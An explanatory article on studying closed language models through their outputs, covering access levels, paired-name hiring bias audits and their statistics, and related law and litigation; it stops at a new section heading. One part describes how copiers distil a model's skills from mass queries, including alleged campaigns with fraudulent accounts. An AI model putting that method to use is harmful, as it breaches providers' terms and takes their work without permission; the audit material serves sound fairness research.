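# Studying released language models from their outputs: bias audits and capability copying

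## What can be learned by querying a model, and who does it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest public models of 2026, keep their leading models on their own servers and charge for access. A customer sends a question or instruction, called a prompt, and gets a reply, but does not see the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training), its code, or the text it was trained on. Researchers call this black-box access.

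The outsiders who query released language models include auditors and competitors. Auditors, who may be academics, regulators or firms hired to do the audit, want to find out whether a model treats people or viewpoints unequally. Competitors query it to build a model of their own with the same skills. The two groups may send almost identical prompts despite these different aims.

### From prompt to reply

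Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rare one, or a digit. For every token in its vocabulary the model then computes a score, the logit, as a candidate for what comes next. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

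Suppose a prompt asks for a grade from 1 to 10 on a résumé, and only three grades have any real chance: "7" with a logit of 2.0, "8" with 1.5 and "6" with 0.5. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 55%, 33% and 12%. At 0.5, they are about 71%, 26% and 3.5%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the answer is always 7. At ordinary settings, the same prompt can therefore give the same résumé a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. Some providers let customers set a seed, a number that fixes the random draw, but even then, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, "Deterministic output isn't guaranteed."

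Recent models write out their reasoning in a trace before they answer, and the grade depends on what that trace contains. Providers often hide or summarise the trace. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, customers cannot switch off this reasoning on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model.

The model also usually receives more than the customer's own text. A system prompt, which is placed ahead of the user's message, sets the model's role, tone and rules. A business that builds on someone else's model writes its own system prompt. In a chat app the provider writes it, and users normally cannot read it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, draws one of its main distinctions between the business deploying a model, which has the system prompts and logs,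 and a regulator who arrives after an incident, who typically has only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside.

It matters exactly what an outsider is querying. The model is the set of weights. The API lets a customer's software send prompts to the model and receive answers, usually for a price per token. The chat product is an app built around a model, with a system prompt and often tools such as web search. One name can cover all three. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to chat subscribers, to developers through its own platform, and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI has a separate API entry, "chat-latest", which points to the newest model available to paying ChatGPT users. The company updates it regularly and recommends other models for production work, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

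Providers may also put software between the customer and the weights. The safety classifiers described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* can decline a request, and the API then returns the refusal as a normal, successful response. Testing the API does not test the chat app, and an auditor who tests the app cannot easily tell which parts of its behaviour come from the weights.

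### Levels of access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, rank access to a language model from least to most: the text of its replies, the probabilities of its words, and its internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Their ranking omits fine-tuning, which fits between the probabilities and the full weights.

From a model's text output alone, an auditor can learn how the model answers a given prompt and, by repeating the prompt, how often it gives each answer. There are far too many possible prompts to sample thoroughly, and as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out, results depend on the techniques an evaluator uses to elicit the behaviour.

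An auditor learns more from each query when the model returns token probabilities. In the résumé example, if a different name at the top lowers the logit of "8" from 1.5 to 1.3 and changes nothing else, the chance of an 8 falls from 33% to 29% and the average grade from 7.21 to 7.16. An auditor who can read the probabilities of all three grades (6, 7 and 8) sees this with one query per name, while one who gets only text needs roughly 1,250 replies per name before so small a gap reaches twice its standard error. Goyal and colleagues call two resources fungible when an auditor can trade one for the other without losing accuracy, and here extra queries make up for missing probabilities. Probabilities help less when a model reasons first, because those at the final step describe only the grade that follows one particular trace, and another run would produce another trace.

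Leading providers have been withdrawing this level of access, though not uniformly. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, returns no log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is how APIs usually report them). Two older models still returned them in January 2026 with reasoning turned off, according to a customer in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* on OpenAI's developer forum. Google Cloud documents a setting that returns the log probability of each token the model generates.

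Users are also losing control over the randomness of outputs. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, and Anthropic tells customers of Claude Fable 5.2 to omit the setting. Google Cloud tells customers moving to Gemini 4 to remove it, having already advised against it for Gemini 3, saying that "the model manages its own sampling." Auditors of these models can no longer lower the temperature to reduce random variation, so they have to average over repeated queries.

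With fine-tuning access, a customer supplies example prompts with the answers they want, and the provider's system adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions move closer to those answers. The customer never receives the weights but can compare the model before and after, which can show, for instance, how few examples it takes to undo a refusal. OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning. Under its published timetable, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on May 7, 2026, those with no recent use of a tuned model lost it on July 2, and the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027. Google is expanding what it offers. It provides supervised fine-tuning for some Gemini models, and in September 2026 it added a preview of reinforcement learning fine-tuning to its cloud console, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform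 release notes* (2026). In that method, the customer supplies a rule for scoring answers instead of the answers themselves.

Someone who holds the full weights has white-box access. They can run the model on their own machines at any temperature, read every logit and internal activation, change parts of the network, and keep testing after the developer has withdrawn the product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not give the public the weights of their flagship models. The weights of some other models are public, including Google's smaller Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, both of which appear in Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. Weights do not include training data, source code, documentation or logs, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies separately as "outside-the-box" access.

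Writers on auditing often call the middle of this range "grey-box" access, but they disagree on what it includes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* includes log probabilities and fine-tuning in grey-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts custom fine-tuning as "outside-the-box" access, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses "grey-box" for the access of a business that deploys a model and has its logs and system prompts. Describing an auditor's access as grey-box therefore means little without a list of what the auditor could access.

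In 2026, most outsiders get little beyond a model's text outputs. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes how external researchers often rely on black-box interaction, while a company's own teams may have full access. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that third-party access to the most advanced systems remains at the developer's discretion. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues recount that the researchers could not query the main model involved and worked from seven questions agreed in advance.

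Companies defend these limits by citing trade secrets and the privacy of personal data. The risk of copying gives them another reason. Goyal and colleagues note that API access is already enough to infer some of a model's characteristics, extract some of its training data, and train a competing model on its answers.

### One prompt, two uses

In a single prompt, a person can give a model a résumé, a description of a junior accounting job and a short rubric, and ask it to grade the applicant from 1 to 10 and explain the grade.

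A paired-prompt audit is the basic form of a bias audit, which tests whether a model's outputs differ unfairly between groups of people or between viewpoints. The auditor asks the model to grade a job applicant, then sends the same prompt again with only the name changed, for example from one that most readers would associate with a white man to one they would associate with a Black woman. If the grades are 8 and 7, the auditor records the difference, 1. The qualifications, the rubric and the model's general severity as a grader affect both grades alike, so subtracting removes their effect. One pair proves very little, because the same prompt can produce a 7 or an 8 by chance. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, therefore sent each combination of name and prompt 100 times. With 40 names and 42 prompts, some of them about hiring, this produced 168,000 replies.

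The copier sends thousands of different prompts, once each, changing the résumé, the job and the rubric every time. No two prompts need to match. The copier keeps each full answer, including the grade and the explanation, paired with its prompt. Subtracting one answer from another would remove the model's skill at reading a résumé against a rubric, which is what the copier wants.

Capability copying is the use of a model's outputs to build another model with some of the same skills. The usual method is distillation, in which one model, the student, is trained on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer needs a large set of prompts and the teacher's answers to them, but doesn't need access to the teacher's weights.

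A copier can train a student model to imitate the teacher's graded answers, including the explanations, or use the teacher as a reward model, which scores a second model's attempts during training so that it learns which were good. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists rubric-based grading of this sort among the requests the company attributes to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It also gives an example of a harmless-looking prompt, a request for careful and well-reasoned data analysis, that Anthropic considers suspicious only when variants arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

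Bias audits and capability copying are both inexpensive to start. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. If the résumé prompt and the reply are 1,000 tokens each, one query costs 4.8 cents. The auditor's pair of queries then costs 9.6 cents, and the copier's 10,000 variants cost $480.

| | Bias audit | Capability copying |
|---|---|---|
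| Quantity sought | The difference between answers to matched prompts | The skill contained in the answers |
| Number of queries | Two for one comparison; 168,000 in the audit by Salinas and colleagues | Thousands for one narrow task; over 16 million across the three campaigns Anthropic alleges |
| What is kept | The grades, and which name went with each | Every prompt with its full answer |
| What counts as success | An estimate of the gap that holds up when someone repeats the test | A student that grades new résumés well |
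| Who may object | The provider, if the auditor asks for more access than it sells | The provider, if its terms forbid the use; governments, on security grounds |

Those who object to copying rarely object to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Google Cloud offers distillation for open models as a paid service. Anthropic objects to distillation without permission. It says competitors used fraudulent accounts to take outputs from its models, violating its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China.

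## Bias as a difference between matched prompts

A paired-prompt audit can compare two graded résumés by subtracting one grade from the other. When there are thousands of pairs, the auditor has to choose a measure to summarize them, and the four in common use can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Four ways to count

Suppose a model answers yes or no when asked whether an employer should interview an applicant. The auditor submits every résumé twice, once under a distinctively white name and once under a distinctively Black one. Each of the n pairs of answers falls into one of four groups: yes to both names (a pairs), yes to the white name only (b), yes to the Black name only (c), or no to both (d).

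The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of receiving a given outcome. Here the outcome is a yes, so the gap is

(a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n

The pairs in which both names got the same answer cancel out, leaving the signed gap between matched pairs on the right, which is positive if white names do better and negative if Black names do. The parity gap and the signed gap are therefore the same number on matched prompts. They can differ for real applicants, who don't come in matched pairs. An employer can compute a parity gap from its own records, but that figure includes any difference in experience or qualifications between the groups, so the employer can't tell from the gap alone how much of it comes from the model.

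The flip rate is the share of pairs whose answers differ in either direction:

(b + c)/n

The four-fifths rule comes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal law on job discrimination. Instead of subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's, the auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one. Under the rule, a ratio of 80% or lower is particularly concerning, according to Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*.

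These invented decisions by two models on the same eight résumés show how far the measures can diverge:

| Résumé | Model A, white name | Model A, Black name | Model B, white name | Model B, Black name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 | no | yes | no | no |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | no | no |
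| 8 | no | no | no | no |

Model A accepts four résumés with white names and four with Black names, so its signed gap is zero and its four-fifths ratio is 100%. Yet its answer depends on the name for half of the résumés. Model B's answer depends on the name for one résumé in eight, but its signed gap is 12.5 points and its ratio is 75%, so only Model B fails the four-fifths rule.

The flip rate detects the bias in Model A, but it also counts some flips that have nothing to do with names, because a model's answers vary from run to run. An auditor has to measure the rate of these random flips separately. They mostly cancel out of the signed gap because they fall about equally in both directions.

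The four-fifths ratio also depends heavily on a model's overall acceptance rate. Rates of 92% and 90% give a ratio of 98%, while rates of 4% and 2% give a ratio of 50%, although the gap is two percentage points in both cases.

### From help-wanted ads to language models

Researchers ran paired tests on people long before language models existed. Early versions sent matched pairs of actors to job interviews. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) point out two problems with this method. Employers never see two actors as identical, and the actors know what the study is looking for. In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan instead answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, usually four to an ad, and assigned the names at random. They took the names from Massachusetts birth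 records and dropped any that people in Chicago did not readily link to the expected race.

Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points and a ratio of 67%, well below four-fifths. A white name brought as many extra callbacks as an estimated eight more years of experience.

They also compared the results for each ad. About 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly because they called no one. White applicants did better at 8.4% of the ads and Black applicants at 3.5%, and the average gap is what remained after these opposite differences partly cancelled. However, the four résumés sent to each employer differed, so the two groups' résumés matched on average across the experiment but not within each ad. Some employers who seem to have favoured one group may have preferred a particular résumé.

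Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, sending 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each with one distinctively white and one distinctively Black name. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points after adjustment for other characteristics. The ratio is 92%, which passes the four-fifths rule. Kline, Rose and Walters still identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and they estimate that the worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. They found no significant average gap between men and women, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women, the same pattern as in Model A but across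 employers.

Whether differences that cancel out on average still count as discrimination is partly a legal question. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating a person differently because of race or sex, from disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule harms one group more without a sound justification. Kline and colleagues write that an employer whose decision to contact an applicant depends on perceived race has engaged in disparate treatment. On that view, every decision changed by race is a violation, whatever the average difference. Salinas and colleagues interpret their own audit of language models more cautiously. They measure the effect of names, which correlate with race but are not race, so they treat any gap as possible evidence of disparate impact. They note that some legal scholars disagree.

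Language models make the paired design easier to run. An employer might notice receiving the same résumé under two names, but a model queried through an API has no memory of earlier requests unless the customer includes them. An auditor can therefore send pairs of prompts that are identical except for the name, and as many pairs as the budget allows.

The early audits conflicted. Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 and several other models for advice about a named person, such as what starting salary to offer or how much to pay for a used bicycle. The advice was least favorable for names associated with Black women. Adding a number to the prompt, such as the applicant's previous salary, removed most of the gaps. Gaebler and colleagues started from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, changing names, pronouns and other signs of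 race and gender. They had eight models rate the applicants from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately above men and, in general, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately above white ones.

Both studies included GPT-3.5, so the difference in direction does not come simply from testing different products. The studies also used different tasks, with one asking what to pay someone and the other asking whether to hire them.

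### An audit of fourteen models

In the largest audit of this kind, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models from eight developers, following the design of Kline and colleagues as closely as possible. They took 6,007 real entry-level job postings and built four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their first and last names. After dropping a few postings with missing fields, they had 24,024 pairs for each model.

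The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only yes or no on whether to advance the applicant to a phone screen. The authors set the temperature to zero. The table gives their counts for race, with the models in the paper's order of release. The flip rates follow from the counts.

| Model | Share of applicants given a yes | Yes to white name only | Yes to Black name only | Signed gap (points) | Flip rate |
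|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | 3.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | 8.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
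| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | 9.2% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the panel from 2023, accepted the white name and refused the Black one in 953 of 24,024 pairs, and did the reverse in 443. The difference of 510 pairs gives a signed gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

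To check whether chance could produce such a gap, the authors used McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs that flipped. If the names made no systematic difference, each flip would be like the toss of a fair coin, and b and c would come out close to each other. The test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

By chance alone, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty and 10.83 one time in a thousand, so a value of 185.6 rules out chance for practical purposes. The test treats all pairs as independent, which is not quite right because four pairs share each job posting. Resampling whole postings to account for this gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

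None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. With fourteen tests, one or two can look significant by chance. After the authors corrected for this, the results for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast were no longer significant, leaving seven models that favoured Black names. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the twelve other models with gender results, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku, and two showed no gap.

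The paper emphasizes the change of sign, but a signed gap can hide flips that cancel out. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-oss-120b have the same gap of 39 pairs, yet Llama-3.3-70B flipped on 3.7% of its pairs and GPT-oss-120b on 11.7%. GPT-oss-120b said yes to only about 13% of applicants, so roughly 45% of its yeses went to someone whose twin it refused. GPT-5.4-mini, with no significant gap, flipped more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did. Gao and colleagues treat answers at temperature zero as deterministic, which providers do not promise, and they did not repeat prompts. Their data therefore cannot separate the flips that names caused from those that would have happened anyway.

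Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models from favouring white names to favouring Black ones, and then towards neutrality as the methods improved. The evidence for this is thin. The paper compares finished models and doesn't observe their training. It uses only one model to represent the period before 2024, and Gaebler and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 leaned the opposite way when it rated teachers. Among recent models, the paper's clearest example of neutrality is GPT-5.4-mini, the only GPT-5 model tested, and the researchers turned off its reasoning to get one-word answers. An employer who leaves the reasoning on may get different decisions. The same test can't be run on models that always reason, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

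Some smaller points also call for caution. The paper describes the GPT-3.5-turbo gap as larger than the human gap, which it puts at 1.6 points, but the headline figure in Kline and colleagues is 2.1 points, about equal to the GPT-3.5-turbo gap. GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test with the same prompt, and the paper does not explain why. Because the model gives a one-word answer at temperature zero, the audit detects the effect of a name only if it switches the answer between yes and no. If a different name lowers the probability of a yes from 90% to 60%, the answer is still yes.

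The choice of output can even reverse the result. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. The models gave a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was 1% to 3% higher for men. GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points in the yes-or-no test of Gao and colleagues, but as the regular recruiter it estimated $899 more for men. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because Keita and colleagues also varied descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, which account for a good part of the salary difference. But an employer might well use one model both to pick candidates and to suggest their pay, and an audit of either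 task could miss a bias in the other.

### Hard cases for the definition

Most of the significant gaps in the table favour Black names, and people disagree about whether to call that bias. Gao and colleagues do, arguing that a screener that favours either group fails to treat applicants equally. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination against people of any race. The four-fifths ratio also applies to every group, since it compares each one with whichever group does best.

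If the people at the next stage of hiring favour white names by two points, an opposite tilt in the screening software could bring the final results closer to equal on average, but it would work badly in particular cases. Kline and colleagues found discrimination concentrated in a minority of companies, so a uniform tilt would overcorrect at most employers and undercorrect at the worst. Most of the applicants who gained would not be the ones who had lost. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a summary of later work by Gaebler's group from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, warns against treating such a tilt as a "fairness fix" and suggests it may be an overcorrection in training. An audit should therefore report the gap and its direction, and count it as a difference in treatment either way. Counting pairs cannot settle whether a given tilt is a defensible remedy for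 past discrimination.

Medicine is a harder case because the trait can affect the right answer. If a 65-year-old man tells a chatbot that he has trouble passing urine, a good reply mentions the prostate, which would be irrelevant for a woman with the same complaint. The flip rate on such pairs would be 100% without any unfairness. Or suppose 10% of the men and 2% of the women who describe a certain set of symptoms have a particular disease. A model that recommended a test only to the patients with the disease, and to all of them, would have a signed gap of 8 points and a ratio of 20%, far below four-fifths. Forcing the gap to zero would mean testing women without the disease or missing men who have it.

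The paired design assumes that the cue should make no difference. In hiring, the law requires this for race and, with few exceptions, for sex. In medicine, the auditor needs to know the correct answer for each version of the prompt and should compare errors instead, such as whether the model misses a disease more often in women who have it than in men who do. Salinas and colleagues make the related point that, for disparate impact, someone has to examine whether a disparity is justified, and the answer depends on the context. On political questions, people disagree about the correct answer.

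The last hard case is a small gap applied to a very large number of people. With a million applicants in each group, GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12-point gap would give white names 21,200 more yeses than Black names, and Gemini-2.5-flash's 0.37-point gap would produce a difference of 3,700. Applicant numbers this large are realistic. Workday, whose software many large employers use for job applications, told a court that its tools had been involved in 1.1 billion rejections during the period covered by a lawsuit, according to the legal blog Law and the Workplace (2025).

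The four-fifths rule rarely detects gaps of this kind. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the ratio of acceptance rates is about 98% because the model accepted almost everyone, yet it rejected Black names about a quarter more often than white ones. The only result in the audit that falls below four-fifths is Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women, at about 79%.

Small gaps also take many pairs to detect. The standard error of the signed gap is roughly √(flip rate / number of pairs). At GPT-3.5-turbo's flip rate, an auditor with 500 pairs would have a standard error of about 1.1 points and would miss a 2.12-point gap about half the time. Confirming Gemini-2.5-flash's 0.37-point gap takes roughly 24,000 pairs, about as many as Gao and colleagues had. A small audit that finds no gap therefore does not rule out one that would affect thousands of people.

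A two-point gap in phone screens does not necessarily mean that thousands of people would lose jobs, because a phone screen is not a job offer. Bertrand and Mullainathan said they could not translate their own callback gaps into gaps in hiring or pay. But a vendor or a large employer has good reason to care about the gap, even if a single applicant would never notice it.

### Local Law 144 and the Workday case

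New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires a bias audit when an employer uses an automated tool to classify or recommend people for jobs. An independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and gender category by dividing its selection rate by that of the most-selected category. The results must be public.

This is the same calculation as the four-fifths rule, without the threshold. As Gaebler and colleagues point out, the law does not require employers to do anything if an audit finds a disparity, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Only nineteen audits appeared in the law's first six months.

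The law also does not require matched pairs, so its ratios reflect who applied as well as how the tool treated them. Gaebler and colleagues had this problem when they computed impact ratios for their Texas applicants. When only the top rating counted as a pass, the ratios favoured Black and Hispanic applicants. When a 4 also counted, they favoured white applicants, and when a 3 did too, the groups came out nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise because there were so few applicants. Gaebler and colleagues could not tell whether the differences came from the model or from the applicants' qualifications, so they turned to matched versions.

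Matched pairs can also miss bias, as the same authors acknowledge. If software deletes the name before the model reads the application, a name-swap audit will find no gap. The model may still respond to other signs of race or sex, or rely on a requirement that excludes one group for no good reason. An impact ratio can detect such harm, so a careful auditor would compute both measures. Averages can mislead too. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

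Local Law 144 remains in force, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but enforcement has been weak. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, cites a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller that criticised the enforcement. Mills also describes a stricter Connecticut law, in effect since October 1, 2026, that bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

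The main court case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in northern California. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the plaintiffs say that Workday's screening tools learned from biased data or reproduce employers' past discrimination. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to sue together. Workday had objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers, but the court said the applicants shared an injury whatever their qualifications, because each had lost the chance to compete on equal terms. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the court refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company.

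More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to reject those classes and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. It says customers choose whether to turn on the disputed features, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that the features scored them. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

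The argument about who was scored is serious, because an applicant the software never ranked cannot have lost out through its ranking. The comparison of employers is much weaker, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will report rejections from every kind of employer. Their reports are therefore little evidence of what the software did.

A paired test could help with part of this dispute. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the company handed over did not include it. An auditor who writes the résumés would not need that data, because they could change only the graduation year and compare the scores. But the auditor would need access to the tools as employers had configured them, and a gap in scores would still not show which applicants the tools had scored or whether Workday is liable for its customers' decisions. The court has not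 yet ruled on whether the tools discriminate. It will hear both of Workday's November filings on March 9, 2027.

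## When a measured difference is not a bias

An auditor who finds a gap between a model's answers for two names still has to show that race or sex caused it. The model may have changed its answer at random. The names may have suggested something besides race, or the layout of the question may have favoured one applicant. An auditor who makes enough comparisons will also find a gap by chance.

### Answers that change on their own

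The noise floor is how often a model changes its answer when given the same prompt again. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it for a medical agent, a model that works through a patient's case in several steps. They ran 16 fictional cases ten times each through a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5. In every run the model made six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to move the patient to intensive care. Two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7% of decisions on average. The rate was 2.2% for intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious with a controlled drug, a decision for which they gave the model no criteria. Across the six models they tested, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

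An auditor who changed the patient's race and saw 9% of the first model's decisions flip would therefore have learned almost nothing.

Random flips tend to cancel out of the signed gap, but they make it harder to measure. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 pairs of résumés to a model that never answers at random, and the name decides the answer in 20 pairs, always in favour of the white name. Now suppose that 160 of the other pairs are borderline, and the model says yes to each résumé in them half the time, whatever the name. The two answers in a borderline pair differ half the time, which adds about 80 flips, about 40 in each direction.

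| | No random answers | 160 borderline résumés |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to white name only | 20 | 60 |
| Yes to Black name only | 0 | 40 |
| Flip rate | 2% | 10% |
| Signed gap | 2 points | 2 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.4 points | 1.0 point |
| McNemar's statistic | 18.1 | 3.6 |

The flip rate has risen fivefold, but the expected gap has not changed. These are averages over many audits. In a single audit, the 80 random flips might split 45 to 35, making the gap 3 points, or 35 to 45, making it 1 point. McNemar's statistic has also fallen below the usual threshold of 3.84, so an auditor could easily dismiss a real bias as chance. More pairs or repeated runs would fix this.

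Comparing the flip rate with the noise floor is a poor way to detect bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected flip rate equals the average noise floor of the two versions plus the square of the name's effect. Suppose a résumé gets a yes 70% of the time with a white name and 60% of the time with a Black name. The noise floor, which is how often two identical prompts get different answers, is 42% for the white name and 48% for the Black name, an average of 45%. The flip rate, which is how often two prompts with different names get different answers, is 46%. The ten-point bias adds only one point to the flip rate (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which few audits could detect. The signed gap between the two yes rates shows all ten points, but biases in opposite directions on different résumés can cancel out in the average. To find those, an auditor has to send each prompt many times and estimate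 the chance of a yes for each résumé separately.

Setting the temperature to zero, where a provider still allows it, makes a model's answers vary less between runs. Three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own machine then gave the same answers every time. A model hosted by an outside company still disagreed with itself in 2.3% of comparisons, down from about 10% at a temperature of 1. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which shifts the logits slightly. A test at temperature zero is also weak evidence of how an employer's software behaves at a higher setting. And a noise floor goes out of date if the provider changes the model behind the API without notice.

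### The same group, signalled four ways

Auditors usually signal race with a name. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways to signal a user's demographic group, using 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked for advice on health, salary or law, and the researchers chose questions whose right answer did not depend on race or sex. They gave the model the user's first name, stated the user's race and sex, put an earlier conversation with a real user from that group before the question, or rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English.

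The three tasks and three models make nine combinations. In eight of them, at least two cues pointed in opposite directions on race, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count for gender was also eight. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues on the direction 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

These percentages need care because the majority of cues may be wrong. Names rarely differed from the majority. Dialect differed most often, and the dialect test is the least clean of the four because it compares African American English with standard English, which mixes race with informality. With millions of prompts, two differences can also be statistically distinct even when both are small. Most of the gaps for names and earlier conversations were close to zero.

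Part of the explanation is that models often don't pick up on a cue. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99.3% of the prompts that stated the user was Black. For prompts with distinctively Black names, it did so 8.6% to 35.6% of the time, depending on the list of names. An audit that finds no gap between names may therefore have tested a model that mostly ignored them. But a model's guess doesn't reliably show whether a cue affects its answers. OLMo never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than the other two models' answers.

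A name audit measures how a model's output changes with the name it is given. This is reasonable for résumé screening, since almost every application includes a name. It is a weaker test of a chatbot, because users may never give their names, while their writing style is present in every conversation.

### Rating, ranking and the top of the list

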